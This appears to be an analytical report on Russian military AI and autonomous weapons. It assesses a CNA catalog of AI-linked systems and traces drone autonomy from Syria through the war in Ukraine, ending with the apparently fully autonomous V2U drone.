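The Pantsir is a vehicle armed with guns and short-range missiles. Its software could reportedly locate targets, rank them by threat and recommend how to shoot them down, though a crew would still have to act on the recommendation. *Izvestia* again went further in a 2020 headline, saying the Pantsir could repel attacks "without operator input". Edmonds and colleagues more cautiously called it semi-autonomous.

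After several attacks by cheap drones on Russian bases in Syria, the military began developing software to help air-defense crews. The software uses the terrain around a base to predict which route a drone would probably take to stay behind cover. This seems more realistic than using computers to predict wars, because the terrain is known and the developers can check the predictions against test flights.

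### Money, people and chips

In 2021 the main obstacles lay outside the military, in dependence on the state and a shortage of trained people. In Tadjdeh's article, which the American Security Council Foundation reprinted, Edmonds said that Russia's private sector lacked an environment that encouraged risk-taking and entrepreneurship in AI and autonomy. Bendett said that in the United States, by contrast, the government started projects such as the internet and then let companies develop them. Russia had tried to copy Silicon Valley at Skolkovo, an innovation hub near Moscow that opened in 2010. Bendett thought it had worked for some companies and people but probably not on the whole.

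Many specialists were already leaving for better-paid jobs abroad, and the invasion of Ukraine made this much worse. The 2022 review found that tax breaks and cheap mortgages had not persuaded people to stay, and that officials were considering a return to a Soviet rule that required state-funded graduates to work for assigned employers for three years.

American, European and South Korean sanctions also ended most cooperation with Russia on AI. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Samsung withdrew, and even the Chinese company Huawei scaled back its Russian work because it feared American penalties. The CNA analysts called the outlook for Russian AI "bleak" and expected Russian AI companies to depend even more on the state.

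Some of these obstacles have persisted more than others, and the loss of people still looks serious. According to T-invariant's *From Boutique Research Institute to Science Strike Force* (2026), only 141 of the 358 researchers who worked in 2021 at Skoltech, the university at Skolkovo, were still affiliated with it in 2026. That figure probably overstates the national loss, because Skoltech had unusually strong foreign ties and some of those who left may have taken other jobs in Russia. The government aims to increase the number of AI specialists graduating each year from 3,048 in 2022 to 15,500 by 2030, but this target doesn't account for how many of them will leave Russia.

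Sanctions have kept fewer foreign chips out of Russian weapons than the CNA analysts expected. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, examined 705 AI-related components recovered from Russian uncrewed systems. More than half came from companies headquartered in the United States, including 57 percent of the processors and 69 percent of the memory. Less than 9 percent came from Chinese companies. A US Army paper, T2COM's *Russia Benefitting in Ukraine War From AI Collaboration With U.S. Adversaries* (2025), gives more weight to Chinese parts. Both accounts could be right, since a count by headquarters does not show who sold the chips to Russia or where.

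Drone chips are small and easy to smuggle, but a large computing center needs thousands of powerful processors. Russia's AI strategy sets a goal of one exaflop (a quintillion calculations per second) of computing capacity by 2030, up from 0.073. According to the strategy itself, Russia has limited access to advanced computing. Russian developers therefore adapt models that foreign companies have already trained and released, such as America's Llama, France's Mistral and China's Qwen. This spares them the initial training, which is the most expensive stage, but leaves them dependent on what those companies choose to publish.

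The weakness of private initiative has changed the most. During the war, civilian engineers and volunteer groups have developed much of the useful new technology, and the state has paid to mass-produce it once it worked at the front. Bondar found that companies selling to both civilian and military customers had integrated AI most successfully, because they had more data and more chances to test. Russia therefore had more people willing to take risks than it seemed in 2021, but they lacked a customer until the war.

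State institutes have not caught up. Chatham House (2025) expected the defense industry to face "innovation stagnation" and to keep relying on Soviet-era systems and research. The CSIS study attributes Russia's difficulties with command software more to organization than to technology. The institutes that design the systems are used to building missiles. They still collect users' requirements largely through paper questionnaires, so developers often start work without fully knowing what the troops need. Moscow has responded by centralizing further, including with a new National AI Headquarters above the ministries. This may help settle disputes between them, but it is unlikely to make the institutes faster.

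### What commanders use now

Russia has built some of the foundations of the all-encompassing network that its officers wanted, but has not completed it. The ministry adopted a Russian operating system, Astra Linux, for its control systems in 2013 and has written detailed technical standards. But the part meant for front-line units, the unified tactical-level control system, failed. In early 2021 Russia's arms export agency was showing the system to buyers in Abu Dhabi, and a Russian military weekly boasted that it had succeeded where an American counterpart had not. CSIS reports that in the field the system had unreliable data links and little protection against jamming, and did not work consistently across units.

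Russian troops improvised instead. They marked targets in AlpineQuest, a map application for hikers, and shared live drone video on Discord, a chat service for gamers. Russia banned Discord in 2024, although many units kept using it. In early 2025, a version of AlpineQuest with hidden spyware spread among the troops and leaked their locations.

The most important replacement is Glaz/Groza, whose developer is unknown. It reached its first units in early 2024 and was fairly widespread by August 2025. A drone operator places a crosshair on a target and clicks once. Glaz, the program on the drone's controller, works out the coordinates and sends them to a tablet running Groza. Groza uses stored firing tables to calculate how to aim the guns, and an officer sends the instructions to the crew. When the first shell lands, the drone operator marks the spot and Groza calculates the correction. The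 process takes a few minutes instead of the hours it took before.

Glaz/Groza does on a small scale what was promised for a whole fleet in the Caspian drill. None of the steps described above needs AI, and people choose the target and give the order. In early 2025 Russian military scholars admitted that their forces still had no full system for managing drones and were one and a half to two years behind Ukraine, which had one called Delta. In August 2025 Belousov announced Svod, another attempt at a common battlefield picture. The ministry planned to start trials with units that fall, but Bondar could not tell whether Svod was new or a reworked version of earlier projects.

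AI has advanced furthest in recognizing objects, the first item on the foundation's 2018 list. The Russian military rates its image and signal processing at 6 to 9 on a nine-point readiness scale, where 9 means proven in use. To improve this processing, the ministry began collecting drone video and strike results in a database in 2025, with each operator's footage tied to a personal number. Instructors use the data to assess their pupils, and engineers use it to train new models.

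Russian writers still hope for an AI assistant that would forecast how far an attack will get, how fast it will move and how many losses it will bring, and then offer the commander alternative plans. Such an assistant would have to interpret military documents, but the Russian military rates its language tools at only 1 to 3 and has no certified ones in use. When planning and running an operation, commanders spend more than 55 percent of their time preparing, presenting and approving documents. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s Defense Ministry Launches Major Bureaucracy Overhaul* (2025), the ministry began a large reform in October 2025 to digitize its bureaucracy and free commanders from clerical work, but the reform covers matters such as procurement, construction and health care, not combat operations.

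## Which uncrewed systems was Russia building, and how autonomous were they?

Most of the projects that Russian sources linked to military AI were uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and boats rather than software for headquarters. In 2021 most of these machines were prototypes, and human operators controlled the drones that Russian forces flew. The V2U, the Russian drone that has since come closest to full autonomy, was not publicly known then and is not in the CNA team's catalog.

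### The catalog and the figure of 150

Edmonds and colleagues listed every system they could find in an appendix and sorted the entries by four stages of development:

1. **Basic research:** a developer has announced the project and roughly what it is for.
2. **Prototype development:** a prototype is going through field tests.
3. **Fielded prototype:** a small number of prototypes are undergoing tougher trials, sometimes in Syria.
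4. **Production:** the military has accepted the system and factories are building it.

The team inferred these stages from announcements by manufacturers, officers and journalists. A stage could also refer to the vehicle and not its AI. For example, the catalog lists the Kamaz truck as in production, but the self-driving version was a university project. It had driven about 3,000 kilometers on the university's grounds with a driver still on board, and the sources on it mentioned no military use.

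The team set a low bar for including systems in its catalog because it wanted to map the whole field. News reports often said only that a system had "AI components", and the team included those systems anyway. The catalog therefore includes a drone disguised as an owl, a disc-shaped aircraft that inspects oil and gas facilities, a drone for rescuing people from burning buildings, and an underwater vehicle that its own entry describes as remotely operated. It also lists a family of combat drones that MiG had never shown in public, and it lists a sea mine named Surface twice.

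Lieutenant General Groen told Tadjdeh that the study had identified more than 150 "AI-enabled" military systems. The appendix has roughly 150 entries, so he seems to have counted all of them. This overstates the finding, because "AI-enabled" suggests that the AI exists and does something useful, and a system could be listed without meeting that standard.

Evidence of autonomy could be thin. For the POM-3 antipersonnel mine, the claim that it could tell a soldier from a farmer came from the head of the institute that designed it. A seismic sensor in the ground picks up footsteps, and an algorithm compares them with the pattern of a soldier walking with equipment. If the algorithm detects a threat within range, the mine throws its warhead 1 to 1.5 meters into the air and detonates it, with a reported kill radius of 12 meters.

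Edmonds and colleagues pointed out that sea mines already matched ships against recorded signatures, so it was unclear what was new about the POM-3 or what role AI played in it. They also couldn't tell what the designers had assumed about how soldiers and civilians walk. A farmer carrying a heavy sack may sound much like a soldier carrying a pack, and footsteps don't reveal which army a soldier belongs to. The designers had an obvious interest in claiming that the mine could distinguish between targets, and the team's profile of it cites no test results.

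### Ground robots

The ground robots that had reached production seem to have had little autonomy. The Uran-6 clears mines and the Uran-9 is a small armed vehicle. Russia tried both in Syria, and by 2021 both were entering service. According to Chatham House, the Uran-9's operator sits up to four kilometers away, so it is closer to a remote-controlled tank than to a robot that fights by itself. Even basic facts about these machines could be uncertain. The CNA catalog describes a third model, the Uran-14, as a demining robot, while Chatham House, citing the CNA study, describes it as a firefighting robot.

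Marker was a more ambitious robot that the Advanced Research Foundation built with the company Android Technology to test machine vision, voice control and cooperation between robots. The foundation planned two tracked variants, two wheeled ones and a fifth based on what the engineers learned from those four. Marker could carry a machine gun, anti-tank missiles or grenade launchers, and was meant to launch small drones. A soldier could point out a target to it by aiming a rifle. The foundation also announced that Marker had driven 30 kilometers across rough country in autonomous mode, but this does not show whether it could shoot autonomously.

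In CNAS's *Transcript from Russian Advances in Military Automation and AI* (2020), Bendett said the plan was for Marker to become "a fully autonomous weapon". He explained that the operator would only designate the target, and the robot would choose its route and the best weapon to use. Under the American rules, that would be a semi-autonomous weapon, because a human selects the target.

Edmonds and colleagues did not think Russia could yet build the fully autonomous vehicles the foundation had in mind. The makers of the T-14 Armata tank said its uncrewed version would demonstrate technology and not go into mass production. Russian companies increasingly preferred to convert existing tanks and armored vehicles, often to remote control, because this was faster and cheaper than designing robots from scratch.

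### Combat drones, and the case of Altius

The S-70 Okhotnik is a stealthy combat drone that weighs about 20 tons. The Ministry of Defense wants it to fly as a "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that takes orders from the pilot of a nearby fighter, in this case the Su-57. The two flew together for the first time in September 2019. The ministry later claimed that such a pairing might replace whole squadrons of crewed aircraft, but the tests it had made public were limited evidence for that. An official said in April 2021 that Okhotnik would begin entering service in 2024.

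Altius is a long-range drone that had been in development since 2011. It could reportedly stay in the air for 24 to 48 hours, fly up to 10,000 kilometers and carry a ton of bombs and missiles. Its planned autonomy is a useful test of the American categories because Russian sources described several different things under the same label:

- **Altius finds its own targets.** The drone plots a route around air defenses, then detects and attacks missile launchers or command centers without an operator's help. This would make it an autonomous weapon system.
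- **Altius receives coordinates.** An operator or a Su-57 pilot finds the target and sends its location. The drone works out the route and the best point to drop its bombs, attacks and flies home. This would make it semi-autonomous, even if nobody touches the controls after the message.

Neither description matched how Russia flew its drones at the time. Edmonds and colleagues noted that operators controlled Russian military drones at every stage of flight. A drone flown this way attacks only targets its operator has chosen, so it is semi-autonomous at most. If the operator also steers it and releases the weapon, it may have little or no autonomy. The catalog nevertheless describes Altius as heading for large-scale production in 2021, with "autonomy for interceptor and ground attack roles".

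The Lancet and the Kub are small, short-range loitering munitions. They looked much less impressive than larger uncrewed aircraft but were far easier to build in quantity. Rostec said that Russian forces had tested both in Syria and would have priority in buying them.

### Underwater vehicles

In the Air Force Times interview, Edmonds advised watching the underwater systems that Russia was developing to attack ships and submarines. This advice made sense for two reasons. Russia's submarines and other undersea technology had remained formidable while much of its navy was weaker. Underwater vehicles also need more autonomy than aircraft because radio signals barely travel through seawater.

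But most of the underwater vehicles in the catalog were for reconnaissance. Galtel, the only one the ministry had admitted using on a military mission in the Middle East, surveyed the seabed off the Syrian port of Tartus. Its two vehicles can work for up to 24 hours and travel up to 100 kilometers, and the system can reportedly survey four square kilometers in 12 hours. Its claimed autonomy is in navigation. Galtel can also work on undersea cables and pipelines, which matters to NATO because cables carry much of the communication between the United States and Europe.

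Vityaz reached the bottom of the Mariana Trench in May 2020. Its developers said AI on board helped it understand its surroundings and make decisions. Reaching that depth was an engineering achievement, but we can infer little about the software from it.

Poseidon is the most dangerous of these vehicles, and its autonomy is the hardest to judge. Edmonds and colleagues described it as essentially a torpedo with a nuclear warhead, meant for coastal targets. Russia had not disclosed how much autonomy or AI Poseidon had, so the team included it based on speculation that seemed reasonable. It would presumably have to navigate a long way on its own. But if an officer chooses the target city before launch, Poseidon is semi-autonomous by the American definition, which has little to do with how destructive a weapon is.

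Apart from Poseidon, the catalog lists only two underwater vehicles for combat, Cephalopod and Nerpa, and both were still development prototypes. Edmonds's warning was therefore more about where Russian engineers were heading than what the navy had. The Surface mine would have been a clearer example of a weapon selecting its own targets. According to Russian press reports, it would identify ships by their sound and magnetic field, letting minesweepers pass while it waited for landing ships.

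### Swarms on paper

Russian planners wanted swarms in every domain. In cities, ground robots would work with groups of drones to find and attack enemy soldiers. In the Arctic, tiny underwater vehicles would keep watch. The Kronshtadt company announced a jet-powered stealth drone, Molniya, that would work in groups to attack aircraft and ground targets. In April 2021, *Izvestia* described an anti-submarine project in which several heavy drones ("hunters") would share data and either attack a submarine or pass its position to a ship.

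Edmonds and colleagues could not tell whether the anti-submarine hunters would form a true swarm or just be a few drones on one network. They had the same doubt about the "swarm" that TASS reported from the army's Kavkaz-2020 exercise. That group included different types of reconnaissance drone (Forpost, Orlan-10 and Eleron-3), and three operators with three screens could produce much the same effect.

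The doubt was justified in Kronshtadt's case. In 2021 the company promised that Grom, a larger combat drone, would direct up to ten Molniyas and reassign their tasks in flight. In 2023 it turned to another drone manufacturer to develop the swarm software, and in 2024 Grom was still in development. Bondar found no public evidence that anyone had fielded such a swarm, and members of the Ukrainian military she spoke to hadn't seen one. Since Russia has been willing to use half-finished weapons in Ukraine, she took the absence of these swarms as a strong sign that the idea was still only a concept. By August 2025 industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy.

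### Lessons from Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh

Russia learned to use drones on a large scale in Syria. By July 2018, its drones had made more than 23,000 flights there, totaling 140,000 hours. According to CNAS, Bendett said that they flew more missions than Russia's crewed aircraft for the first time. The drones found targets, guided airstrikes and corrected artillery fire. The Russian military had fewer than 200 drones in 2012 and 2013, and more than 2,000 by 2020.

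Russia didn't have a true strike drone in Syria. Its drones could find a target, but an aircraft or a gun crew had to hit it, which took time and let mobile targets escape. The Defense Ministry was trying to fix this by April 2021, when it announced that soldiers in Syria had used a wearable command system, Strelets-M, to direct Orion drones in a test strike.

The 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh made the gap more embarrassing. Azerbaijan defeated Armenian forces within weeks using reconnaissance drones, armed drones and loitering munitions along with ground troops. Edmonds and colleagues reported that the Russian defense ministry concluded that numerous small drones are very hard to defend against and that Russia needed its own strike drones and loitering munitions. Both conclusions proved correct, but Russia had little time to act on them before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

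### The first months in Ukraine

CNA's 2022 review assessed Russia's use of uncrewed systems seven months into the invasion. Reconnaissance drones had helped Russian artillery "with some effectiveness", but Ukrainian defenses destroyed so many that Russian units often had no aerial reconnaissance. Long-range combat drones were still scarce, and Russia seemed to be turning to Iran for them. The army used a few demining robots. The analysts saw no combat ground robots or autonomous vehicles at sea, although Russian companies displayed many new ones at that year's army exhibition.

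Russian soldiers relied heavily on the DJI Mavic, a Chinese camera drone for hobbyists and filmmakers, to spot targets and drop small munitions. Volunteers bought many of these drones and trained the soldiers to fly them.

The analysts also found no use of AI by Russian forces in Ukraine. They were rightly cautious about this, because AI has few outward signs. Software that picks out vehicles in a video, for example, leaves no trace unless somebody captures the computer. Their evidence that the ground robots were absent was much stronger, because an armed robot on a road is easy to photograph.

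### Autonomy in the last stage of flight

The first autonomous feature to spread was a modest one, software that can hold a drone on its target for the last moments before it hits. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its operator, often in those moments, and the software makes the jamming much less useful.

Molniya is a cheap fixed-wing drone, unrelated to Kronshtadt's jet of the same name. Civilian engineers and volunteers designed it in garage workshops from foam, plywood and ordinary electronics, and reports of its use in combat began in May 2024. The operator finds a target on the video and locks onto it. The onboard software then corrects the drone's course by following a moving patch that stands out from the background, but it can't tell a tank from a tractor. Molniya is semi-autonomous because a person chooses the target, but if the link fails, the drone continues the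 attack and nobody can call it off.

Molniya went into mass production with state money. Bondar reports that the first model cost about $300 and a version with better optics and a satellite link about $5,000, while a Lancet cost around $50,000. Russian forces launched some 2,200 Molniya-2s and roughly 400 Lancets in September 2025. That month's Molniya-2 launches exceeded the total number of drones the Russian military owned at about the time of the CNA study.

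The Lancet has improved too. One operator said in an interview that he can switch on a feature called "Ira", which steers the drone through its final approach into a moving armored vehicle. Bondar traced the name to IRRA, software that the manufacturer, ZALA Aero, uses on civilian drones to inspect pipelines and spot fires. But when the company said a Lancet had hit a fast Ukrainian sea drone, Ukrainian specialists who studied the video thought a person had probably steered it all the way in.

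Orion, the strike drone that Russia had tested in Syria, did worse. Ukrainian forces shot it down repeatedly, and the wreckage lacked a computer capable of running advanced AI. Bondar concluded that it was a conventionally piloted aircraft with some automated help for its operator. Her four case studies of AI in Russian drones cover Kronshtadt, ZALA Aero, Molniya and the V2U, but not Okhotnik, Altius or Marker, the showpieces of 2021. That selection fits her argument that cheap designs have mattered more in this war than ambitious ones. Poseidon is a weapon for nuclear war, so the fighting in Ukraine provides no evidence of whether it would work.

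### New drone units

The ministry also changed who flies the drones. In August 2024 it set up Rubicon, a combat unit and training center that absorbed experienced volunteer formations. Its crews target Ukrainian drones and the antennas, satellite terminals and supply routes that their operators depend on. They also go to other parts of the front to train local units. Ukrainian soldiers noticed abrupt improvements in Russian tactics where Rubicon appeared.

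In December 2024 Defense Minister Belousov announced a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces. Russia established the branch in 2025, with Rubicon as its leading unit, and it may get its own academy as early as 2027. Bondar argues that training has mattered more than hardware. This is plausible for most Russian drones, because a person still has to find the target, but it applies less to a drone that nobody can control after launch.

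### The V2U

The V2U seems to be such a drone. It carries a warhead of up to three kilograms over 40 to 60 kilometers, and its computer is an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial module for running AI. The drones that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had modems for the mobile phone network, but those it recovered in October and November had no modem or other way to communicate with an operator. They navigate with a laser altimeter and other onboard sensors instead of GPS, and a neural network searches the camera images for vehicles, infrastructure and people.

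Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". The missing modem is strong evidence that nobody controls the later drones in flight, but a drone without a radio could still fly to a place that an officer had picked beforehand. Bondar relies on the recovered software and the drones' behavior to show that they choose their own targets.

Her most striking example is from May 2025, when seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled above them and attacked together. If no operator was involved, this was an autonomous attack by any definition, including the American one. But the earliest V2Us known to lack modems came later, so an operator may have been able to redirect these seven.

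The evidence for swarming is weaker still. The V2Us fly in groups of six or seven, at different heights, with distinctive markings on their wings. If air defenses destroy one, the others reportedly scatter and regroup. Bondar suggests that their cameras recognize the markings, which would let them coordinate without radio, but she says this is an inference. If she is right, the V2Us have flown in combat as a swarm, though a much cruder one than Kronshtadt had promised.
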